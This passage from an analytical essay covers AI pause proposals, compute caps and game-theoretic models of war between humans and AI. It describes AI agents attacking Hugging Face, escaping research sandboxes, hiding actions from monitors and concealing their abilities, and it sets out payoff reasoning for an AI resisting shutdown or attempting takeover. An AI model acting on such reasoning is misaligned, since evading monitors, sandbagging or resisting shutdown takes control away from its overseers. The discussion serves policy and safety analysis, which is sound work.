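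Stopping can also set a precedent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure leads the others to adopt it. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic leads by racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that its standards are far too low to make up for this. His objection applies less to a pause, because a company that pauses sets its example by letting its rivals gain on it.

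### What developers have done

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires for increasingly dangerous models. It used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. We would expect this from the table. A company is right to withdraw a promise it doubts it would keep, but Anthropic also told its rivals that their progress could lead it to continue development.

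Later that year, developers did stop some of their work, mostly because of what their own systems had done. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

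OpenAI's second pause was broader and shorter than its first. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted research environments. They found ways to reach the live internet and to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

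So even 11 days were enough to find and fix real weaknesses, though perhaps not all of them. In October, METR and Redwood Research described an earlier review in which they had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not verified this.

In late September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Withholding a model protects the public from it but doesn't stop the company from building the next one, and OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

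Anthropic's pauses were partial too. At the end of August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training environments for several weeks. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are making the same move. Smaller research runs have continued. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January.

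Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time it won't use the model for research that makes later models more capable, but it may use the model for safety work.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety. In October, Anthropic had also mentioned the delay as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement there carries legal risk, but notes that the company's products kept arriving on schedule.

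Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, says that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones altogether. Their employers have paused only for days or weeks at a time. Even Anthropic's six-week pause was shorter than the gap between the leading American companies, which can be a few months.

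### Proposals to slow down together

A letter entitled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether each company was following its own rules. Next, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, the United States would seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace.

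Developers can endorse a slower pace without giving up much. On 29 September, leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks only its reputation. The temptation to go on, as shown in the table, therefore remains almost as strong as before. Congress had still passed no new law by early December.

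In his second essay, Amodei concludes that only a law can make every company comply. He wants companies to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and he wants the government to be able to block a dangerous release. He would also make companies wait 60–90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. A longer Chinese version of UA.News's article reports that he compares Anthropic's own 14-day wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, because it slows how quickly AI builds better AI.

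The length of the wait matters a great deal. If a company trains a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day rule would keep each model out of capability research for about 12% of the time before its successor arrived, while a 60–90 day rule would keep it out for 50–75% of that time. Either rule would slow progress by less than these percentages, because the older model could continue that research during the wait.

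OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, instead propose limiting how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and raising the limit in steps as companies prove that their safeguards work at each level. UA.News reports that OpenAI suggests measuring a model's abilities by how accurately it predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that developers calculate that accuracy differently, which makes their models hard to compare. Altman and Brockman also don't say what the government should do, or what would happen to a company that went over the limit.

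### Limits on computation

Aguirre wants governments to prevent superintelligence, at least until people know how to build it safely and have jointly decided to do so. He thinks developers should stop before they build a dangerous system, because once they have spent a fortune on it they will be under great pressure to use it, and somebody may steal it. No company or country can easily stop alone, so he proposes that governments stop the companies and make agreements to stop each other. At a minimum, the United States and China would each have to decide that they didn't want superintelligence.

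Aguirre's main tool is a legal cap on computation, with one limit on how much developers could use to train a model and another on how fast they could run it. He compares the necessary chips to enriched uranium, which is scarce, expensive and hard to make. Only ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures the great majority of those chips.

The chips could also help to enforce the limits. A regulator could license each chip to do a certain amount of work, after which it would stop until the regulator renewed the licence. Each chip could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would prevent people from secretly assembling a large cluster. A chip's response time could also show roughly where it was. If it answered a signal within a thousandth of a second, it could be no more than 150 kilometres from the sender, because neither the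 signal nor the reply can travel faster than light.

Aguirre would discourage slightly weaker systems through liability. If a system was highly autonomous, able to do almost anything and at least as capable as the best humans, its developer would be liable for any harm it caused, even if the developer had not been careless. In some cases the developer's executives could face criminal charges. A developer whose system lacked one of these properties could qualify for milder rules. This is meant to lead companies to build powerful tools that don't act on their own, or autonomous systems that do only one job.

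Yudkowsky and Soares want a stricter treaty because they think safety measures will have to work the first time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that nobody should be allowed more computing power than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 unless international inspectors are monitoring it. They would also ban publishing research that makes AI more efficient. This ban is severe, but it addresses a weakness in any cap on computation. Aguirre cites evidence that the computation image recognition systems need to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, then after five years a developer would need only about a hundredth of the computation needed now, and a cap that had once been safe would be far too high.

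### The cost of waiting

Amodei opposes a complete stop partly because people would lose the benefits of AI. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

This is a strong objection to delay, and we can estimate roughly how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose that if advanced AI is put off for a year, 20 million people die whom new medicines would have saved. That is 0.25% of the eight billion people now alive. If we count only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who thinks the danger is substantial, and that a year of research would reduce it appreciably, should support the delay. But if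 companies did nothing useful that year, those deaths would bring no benefit, so the case for a pause depends on what people do during it.

Aguirre replies that tools that help human scientists could give people much of the benefit without the danger. This is plausible for many diseases, although a tool that needs a human at every step would probably work more slowly than a system that ran whole research programmes by itself.

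### Checking and control

A limit on chips is easier to verify than a company's promise to do less of one kind of research. A data centre is large and uses a great deal of power, but Anthropic's engineers might use the same model on the same computer for safety work in the morning and capability research in the afternoon. Evaluators inside the company could notice the difference, which is the best argument for Amodei's first step. They would have to be free to report what they saw, and their reports would have to lead to consequences.

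Aguirre acknowledges that a fixed cap on computation would gradually apply to smaller machines, perhaps even to single processors, because ordinary computers keep getting faster. Regulators would also have to lower the cap as training became more efficient. A system meant for only a few large companies would then apply to more and more people. His plan is therefore most practical in its early years, and governments would have to use that time to find something better.

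Any such system also gives somebody a lot of power. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders get rules that keep out competitors. He argues that large companies can afford audits and evaluators, while firms that make many small models cannot. Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier. But he hasn't said where that line should be, and its position could determine which start-ups survive.

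The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that capture works this way. According to UA.News, he thinks it usually happens slowly and out of public view, and that business loses influence as an issue becomes politically important. This is somewhat reassuring about the motives behind the proposals, but industry lobbyists could still shape the technical rules once the public loses interest.

Companies that privately agree to slow down may be forming an illegal cartel, since they are competitors agreeing to produce less. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be lawful. A law requiring the slowdown would remove that doubt, but it would move power to the state. Aguirre admits that government control of computation would look a lot like nationalising it, though he considers this much safer than nationalising the most powerful AI. He also notes that several authorities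 could share control of the chips, with each licence valid only if enough of them signed it. This partly answers Hanson's fear of a committee strong enough to enforce a global pause, since no single government could switch off everyone else's computers.

### Could a race or a halt lead to war?

American politicians and developers often object that if the United States stops, China will win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief behind this objection the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect that once AI can do most AI research, a country with a small lead will extend it by improving its systems faster than its rivals. They expect that country to then use its systems to develop weapons that can cheaply destroy its rivals' defences, perhaps including their nuclear forces. Someone who believes this will see even a short pause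 as a possible surrender.

The doctrine assumes that the winner can control the superintelligence it builds. If it can't, it gains nothing by coming first. The doctrine also gives the losing country a reason to attack before it is too late. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing exposes the United States to three dangers: China might overtake it, the race might lead to war, and both countries might lose control of AI. They point out that governments can count missiles but can't easily measure what a rival's AI can do, so each side might enter a war expecting to win. Some experts doubt that even a superintelligence could find and destroy every hidden nuclear weapon. But in a crisis, a government that feared losing its weapons this way might fire first.

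Rendall and colleagues also say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States may be creating the rival it fears, but if they are wrong, an American pause could let China catch up. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they are right, and Chinese intentions could change.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could reassure its adversaries by committing never to use powerful AI to threaten their survival. But it would have to make this promise before it had overwhelming power and keep it afterwards. An aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it was strong enough and then break it, much as Bostrom's hostile AI would. Even a sincere government might be replaced by a less scrupulous one. Public promises would be a weak guarantee, because American voters might not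 punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country gained by it.

Patell and Guest still think restraint could help, because a rival doesn't have to be certain that it is safe. The rival may doubt that AI will ever give one country such power, or that the United States would use it, so moderate reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack.

A treaty can also cause a war if the parties have to enforce it by bombing data centres. Limits built into chips would reduce this risk, because an inspector who suspected cheating could withhold a licence instead. These limits would be less useful against a country that made its own chips without them, so the United States and China would both have to take part willingly.

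Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei relies too much on an American slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he says making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened, the United States would, under his plan, resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

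Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But he supports talks with China, and the White House has agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The export controls he favours could help or hinder these talks. They lengthen the lead over China that a slowdown would use up, but they also give China reason to suspect that the United States wants to win the race rather than end it.

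The United States could pause briefly to see whether China would follow, which would limit its losses if China refused. If it has a six-month lead and stops for two months, it would still be four months ahead. Two months would hardly be enough time to write a treaty, but the two countries might be able to agree on a temporary limit and let inspectors into the largest data centres. If China accepted, they could gain years of extra time that neither could have gained alone.

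## Does the prospect of a stronger successor make each side strike first?

A country that expects a rival to overtake it may attack while it can still win. Humans who expected a successor to overtake them could reason the same way, as de Garis's Terrans do, and the successor could guess that they would. But countries quarrel far more often than they go to war, because war is destructive and a deal usually leaves both sides better off. Whether humans and a successor would fight depends partly on whether they could make a deal and trust each other to keep it.

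### Why enemies usually make a deal

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein approaches this question through the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain wars between states. He considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can anticipate what we will do, and have roughly human-level power.

In the model, sides A and B both want a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes what remains after the war destroys a share d. A expects p(1 − d) from war, so it will accept any peaceful share above that. B expects (1 − p)(1 − d), so it will concede up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). If the sides are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, A will accept any share above 0.4 and B will concede up to 0.6. Any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both sides with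 more than they expect from war.

The distance between these two limits is always d, the share that war would destroy. So there is always some deal that both sides prefer to war, and the more destructive the war would be, the wider the range of such deals. If A had only a 10% chance of winning, the range would run from 0.08 to 0.28, so A would get a bad deal but still do better than by fighting.

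Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems might fight anyway. They might disagree about who would win, be unable to trust a deal to last as AI grows stronger, and lack the shared limits that can keep a small war from becoming total.

### Disagreeing about who would win

Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the pot, and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning what remains. Each then expects 0.56 from war, so together they want 1.12 from a pot of 1, and no deal will satisfy both. If each put its chance at 60%, they would want 0.96 in total and could still agree. If war would destroy more than half of the pot, even two sides that were both certain of victory would expect more from an equal split than from fighting.

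Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about the odds of victory more than countries do. Countries can study earlier wars, but there has never been a war between humans and AI. Developers measure AI abilities largely with tests, and nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of military victory. Biological weapons might do nothing to a successor, and the main battles might be over computer networks. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it. A government facing a successor could make the same mistake.

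Two sides that are unsure who would win a war can still make a deal if they agree on the odds. But they might not agree, because AI systems might analyse the evidence differently from humans, and either side might bluff. Goldstein also expects humans to be overconfident. Many people think AI will never be more than an obedient tool, as Tivy's dinner guest did, so they would see nobody to bargain with. If humans were certain of winning and war would destroy a fifth of what was at stake, they would make a deal only with a successor that put its own chance of winning below 25%.

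A successor might also try to look weaker than it is. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Suppose such an AI values being allowed to continue at 10, and tests catch 30% of the AIs that hide their abilities. Hiding is then worth 7 on average, so the AI will hide if the disadvantages of hiding add up to less than 7. In the model, as long as highly capable AIs are fairly rare, even one that is aligned with humans will hide if it values continuing enough. Humans would therefore have the least information about an AI's power when they most needed it. They also could not conclude that an AI was hostile just because they caught it hiding its abilities.

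### A rival that keeps getting stronger

Even if both sides agree about their chances of winning today, those chances may change over time, which is called a power shift. A power shift can lead the declining side to start a preventive war, which means fighting now to avoid fighting a stronger enemy later. Pre-emptive action, by contrast, responds to an attack that is about to happen. Goldstein's examples of preventive motives include Sparta's fear of the growing power of Athens, which Thucydides blamed for the Peloponnesian War, and Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

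In a two-round illustration, humans and a successor must divide a pot worth 1 in each round. Humans would win a war with chance p₁ in the first round and p₂ in the second. If the two sides fight in the first round, the winner takes both pots, but lasting damage shrinks each pot by the share d. Humans can therefore expect 2p₁(1 − d) from fighting in the first round.

If they keep the peace, the best they can hope for in the first round is the whole pot. In the second round, we assume that the successor can take all the gains from a bargain, leaving humans with only what they could expect from war, which is p₂(1 − d). So humans do better by fighting now if

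2p₁(1 − d) > 1 + p₂(1 − d).

Suppose war would destroy a fifth of each pot and humans now have an 80% chance of winning. Fighting now is worth 1.28 to them. If their chance will fall to 20%, peace is worth at most 1.16, so they fight. If it will fall only to 50%, peace is worth up to 1.40, so peace is possible. Humans will fight now if they expect their chance to fall below 35%.

In the first case, war leaves both sides worse off than a deal could. The successor expects only 0.32 from fighting. If it gave humans the whole first pot and promised them 0.4 of the second, they would get 1.40 and it would get 0.60. But nothing would make the successor keep its promise in the second round, when humans would have to settle for 0.16. Humans foresee this, so they fight. Even if the successor made the offer sincerely, it could not prove that it would keep its promise.

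This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If war would destroy half of everything, fighting now would be worth only 0.8, and humans would keep the peace even if they expected to have no chance of winning later. If instead the second pot were nine times as large as the first, fighting now would be worth 6.4 and peace at most 6.04, so humans would fight even if their chance of winning were about to fall only from 80% to 70%. People who think that nearly everything of value lies in the future have a strong reason to worry about even a small loss of power.

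A successor might also make the future richer. Suppose its work would triple the second pot, and destroying it would mean giving up that growth. Humans could then get up to 1.48 by keeping the peace, even though their chance of winning would fall to 20%. Fighting would still be worth 1.28.

Goldstein worries most about sudden shifts. Developers can make AI more capable fairly predictably by using more data and computing power, but new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AI systems that improve AI could speed up progress. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that if power shifts gradually, rational sides may be able to avoid war by continuing to adjust their bargain. The size of each shift matters in the illustration because the first pot can compensate humans for a fall to 50%, but not for a fall to 20%.

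Some deals would shift power. A successor allowed to improve itself a little would be a little stronger at the next negotiation, and one that accepted an off switch would be weaker. Two armies have the same trouble negotiating over a hill that overlooks them both, because whoever holds the hill can demand more next time.

Humans have an option that Sparta lacked against Athens, which was growing by its own efforts. Because people build AI systems, they could stop making them stronger without attacking anyone. In Mohseni's two-period model of this choice, humans halt AI progress if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than they are now. Halting can waste gains that both sides would have shared, a loss that could be avoided if the AI made a promise it could not break. But humans lose far less by halting than by going to war, provided that the developers still control the training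 and their rivals stop too.

Even when the calculation shows that a preventive war would benefit the side that starts it, the war may still be wrong. Under Walzer's test, for instance, a rival's growing strength is not enough to justify an attack.

### Wars without limits

Goldstein's third reason mainly concerns how bad a war would get. He imagines that each side must choose between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets a payoff of 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore prefers limited war if the other chooses it too, but with these numbers it will choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

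Human enemies have often managed this without negotiating. The economist Thomas Schelling attributed their success to focal points, which are conspicuous stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and ordinary bombs. Many of these limits work because they protect both sides. An army spares enemy cities partly because it hopes the enemy will spare its own. But a successor may have no cities, civilians or territory that people could spare in return for their own safety. Its data centres may stand inside human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing other humans.

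This gives us good reason to expect that a war with AI would be terrible, but less reason to expect one to start. In the bargaining model, the more destructive a war would be, the more deals both sides would prefer to fighting, so fear of total war might keep them at peace. That fear would not restrain a successor that expected humans to suffer nearly all the destruction.

### Why a successor might attack out of fear

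An AI might also have a reason to strike first. In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, Wolfhart Totschnig (2025) considers the possibility that an AI might come to see humans as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them for that reason. He says that writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky have neglected this possibility and concentrated on AI that carries out its assigned objective in a way nobody anticipated. If humans and the AI could each destroy the other, the result could be all-out war. Totschnig concludes that trying to keep such an AI under control might bring about the catastrophe that control is meant to prevent.

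Bostrom's treacherous turn is a partial exception to this neglect, because the system in it hides its goals partly to avoid deletion. But that system attacks because it wants something humans would never allow. Totschnig argues that fear might be enough to cause an attack, even if the AI and humans could otherwise have lived together.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) describes a similar situation as a game. Humans either trust the AI or pre-empt it by trying to shut it down. The AI either cooperates or fights. Saklakov mostly ranks the outcomes without assigning values, so the numbers in this table are invented to fit the ranking. The humans' result comes first.

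| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | 10, 10 | −100, 6 |
| Humans pre-empt | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Either humans trust and the AI cooperates, or humans pre-empt and the AI fights. Both sides prefer the first outcome, but each will act on that preference only if it is confident enough that the other will too. With these numbers, the AI will cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that humans will trust it. Humans have far more to lose, so they will strike first if they think there is even a 6% chance that the AI will fight, even if it is actually peaceful.

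If the AI would get 12 instead of 6 by attacking humans who trusted it, it would attack them. Humans could then no longer safely trust it, and only the violent equilibrium would remain. Saklakov argues more generally that no peace can be stable if the AI loses nothing by fighting. An earlier statement of Totschnig's argument, *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), links the argument to the prisoner's dilemma that the two AI developers faced. In a prisoner's dilemma, humans and a successor would fight even if each knew that the other would otherwise stay peaceful. But if the AI would lose by fighting, as in the table, convincing reassurance could be enough to keep the peace.

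### How a plan to fight later could backfire

Saklakov also calculates how much an AI would gain by removing the threat of shutdown. The AI earns a reward of 1 in each period that it runs, and it values each period's reward at 99% of the previous period's. If humans have a 1% chance of shutting it down in each period, it can expect a total reward of about 50 from cooperating. A successful takeover would bring it 99, minus any reward it lost by fighting. So it gains by fighting if that loss is below about 49.

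Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds. We can instead suppose that an attempt may fail, and that the only penalty is shutdown if it does. The AI then gains by trying only if its chance of success is high enough. The table shows how the threat of shutdown changes both thresholds.

| Chance of shutdown in each period | Value of cooperating | A sure takeover pays if it costs less than | A free attempt pays if its chance of success exceeds |
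|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 49 | 51% |
| 5% | 17 | 82 | 17% |

In this model, an AI that expects humans to leave it running has no reason to attack. As shutdown becomes more likely, cooperating is worth less, and the AI becomes willing to attempt a takeover that will probably fail. Saklakov keeps the chance of shutdown fixed but notes that an AI expecting a human attack would have a stronger incentive to fight.

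Anyone who plans to wait until a successor can do harm and then fight it faces a serious problem. If people had discussed the plan publicly, a successor trained on human writing would probably know that humans intended to attack it once it became capable, even if it had done nothing wrong. A system that would otherwise have cooperated might then attack first.

The calculation compares attacking now with never attacking, but a system that is growing stronger might do better to wait. But if it knew roughly when humans would move against it, it could wait only until then and might have to attack before it was ready. That would make it easier to beat than a system that had waited for years, though people might still prefer to avoid the attack.

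Safety measures can make an AI more or less likely to attack. Suppose an AI faces a 1% chance of shutdown in each period, and an attack would have a 30% chance of success. It will not attack, because it would need better than a 51% chance. Its operators then introduce stricter controls, which raise the chance of shutdown to 5% per period and cut the chance of a successful attack to 20%. The AI now needs only a 17% chance, so it attacks. If the controls had cut its chance of success to 10%, it would have stayed peaceful. Totschnig is therefore right that control can provoke an attack, but control that weakens the AI enough can also prevent one. The worst measures raise the risk of shutdown without much reducing the AI's chance of taking over.

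What triggers a shutdown also matters. If humans shut down only systems that attack, the threat gives a system more to lose by fighting and leaves cooperation as valuable as before. If they plan to fight every system that acquires the capacity to harm, a system gains little by cooperating. But even a careful rule might not reassure a successor, because operators make mistakes and governments change their minds.

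People who refuse to build a successor avoid this problem, since a system that doesn't exist cannot strike first. Comparing the chances of winning now and later leaves out this advantage of stopping early.

### Would AI systems act like a country at war?

All these models treat "the AI" as one player that wants to keep existing. Real AI systems might not fit that description.

Saklakov says that almost any goal would give a capable AI a reason to avoid shutdown, because a system that is switched off can't pursue its goal. This argument relies on a mathematical result about goals drawn at random, but developers do not choose goals at random. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that staying in operation could help a system complete a task, but argues that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. The agents that ended their own runs during the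 Hugging Face attack provide some support for this view. But a system that does not value its own survival can still attack to finish a task or protect other copies.

AI systems may also have no government to decide on war or sign a peace treaty. Goldstein replies that they could manage without one by holding votes online, pooling money through digital currencies and using cyberattacks to punish members who defied the group. Even without this organisation, they could fight as scattered guerrillas, and most wars today are civil wars. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated using only a message board, though they were copies of a few models working on similar tasks.

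If AI systems were divided, they would probably be easier to beat, and some might side with humans. But a deal with one group would not bind the rest. Saklakov conjectures that a single AI with something to gain from seizing power could draw all the others into a conflict. Humans would be divided too, and one human faction might offer an AI rewards for help against another.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that a game in which each player moves once is too simple to represent humans and AI. Such a game allows only attack or surrender, although humans could show over time that they are willing to cooperate. This criticism of the trust game is fair, since repeated dealings can build trust. But the paper also says that humans could no longer enforce an equilibrium once AI had surpassed them. A successor might keep its agreements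 for ten years because it still needed human cooperation, then break them once it no longer did.

### When one side is far stronger

Goldstein restricts his argument to AI with roughly human-level power because bargaining models stop being useful when the sides are too unequal. Suppose humans had a 1% chance of beating a successor, and war would destroy only 1% of what the two sides are fighting over. In the model, both sides would still prefer some deals to war, but those deals would give humans only between 1% and 2% of the total. A successor might not think it worth the trouble to negotiate over so little, or might find it easier to take what it wanted. Mohseni similarly expects any damage that humans can do to matter less and less as AI becomes able to produce more.

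An overwhelmingly powerful successor might leave humans alone. Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that humans would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they had. But an AI with open-ended goals could always use more land, energy and materials, and it could deprive people of these without a war by outbidding them.

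The prospect of such a successor still matters before it arrives, while the two sides are close enough in strength for bargaining to make sense. In the two-round example, if humans expect to have no chance of winning later, fighting now is worth 1.28 to them, more than peace, which is worth at most 1. A successor that expects to become unbeatable soon has the opposite incentive. It should avoid a fight now, make whatever concessions keep humans calm, and attack early only if it thinks they are about to attack it.

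## Could an agreement with artificial successors take the place of a fight?

Humans and a successor of similar strength could usually both gain from a deal, but they may fight anyway if neither trusts the other to keep it. The law helps people with this problem. For example, a shopkeeper sends goods to a stranger because a court would make the stranger pay. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the Virginia Law Review, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose extending the same protection to AI systems to make humans safer. They would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. Their argument depends only on how the systems behave, so it doesn't require them to have moral status. Corporations already have these rights, though they aren't thought to have feelings.

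### Why both sides would attack

Salib and Goldstein consider the same kind of AI as Goldstein's paper on war does. They call its power moderate, meaning that such a system might escape human control but would run a real risk in an all-out fight.

Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. The developer may delete it, retrain it or keep everything it earns. If the system shares only 40% of the developer's goals, the developer also has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. If the system resists, the police and the courts will side with the developer. The system therefore has reason to disable everyone who might help the developer, which could mean all of humanity.

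The table shows the resulting game, with the AI's result first. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets a payoff of 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. So both attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Two rival developers face the same kind of prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

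Salib and Goldstein admit that the real situation might be less hostile, with each side attacking only if it fears the other will. They focus on the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

### Why a right to be left alone is not enough

Lawmakers could forbid developers to delete or reprogram an AI unnecessarily, while still letting them make it work all day. Salib and Goldstein suppose that under these rules an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and the humans who exploit it get 3,500. The AI obeys because attacking them would get it only 1,000, and the humans keep exploiting it because leaving it alone would get them only 3,000. This peace lasts only while humans stay selfish, because if they left the AI to pursue its own goals, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

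The arrangement is also fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack would win 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey, and keep more than 3,000 to make exploiting it worthwhile. Those amounts add up to more than 4,000, but there is only 3,999 to divide.

Even when an agreement would benefit both sides, the AI has little reason to believe that humans will keep their promise to protect it. Every protection requires humans to give something up, so they will be tempted to withdraw it, especially if they expect the AI to grow stronger. Salib and Goldstein cite factory farming as evidence that people seldom make sacrifices for other species.

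### How trade is meant to change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a contract in which humans and an AI promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because if either side broke it, there might be nobody left to sue and no court to hear the case. They rely on small contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power from people who own computers, then do another job for more computing power, and so on.

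In their example of a single sale, each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. Without a court, someone who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so neither side dares to trade. If the victim can sue, the cheat has to pay compensation and both end up with 2, so each side does best by keeping the bargain.

A gain of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. But an attack ends the relationship, whereas trade can continue. After 1,667 sales, each side has gained 5,001. The game then looks like this:

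| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

An AI now does better by trading when its partner trades honestly. It also needs property rights, or its owner could take whatever it earned. And it needs the right to sue anyone who damages it, or people could make threats instead of offers. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of the merchants it arrested. Foreigners could not recover money from a merchant in prison, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants.

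Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But these people were dealing with other humans, who were not about to become vastly more capable than they were.

### When the sums fail

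Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side should still attack if it expects the other to. If the AI expects to gain 5,001 from trade, it should keep the peace only if it is 99.9% sure that humans will not attack. At 6,000 it needs to be 50% sure, and at 10,000 only 17%. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than conquest before it offers much safety.

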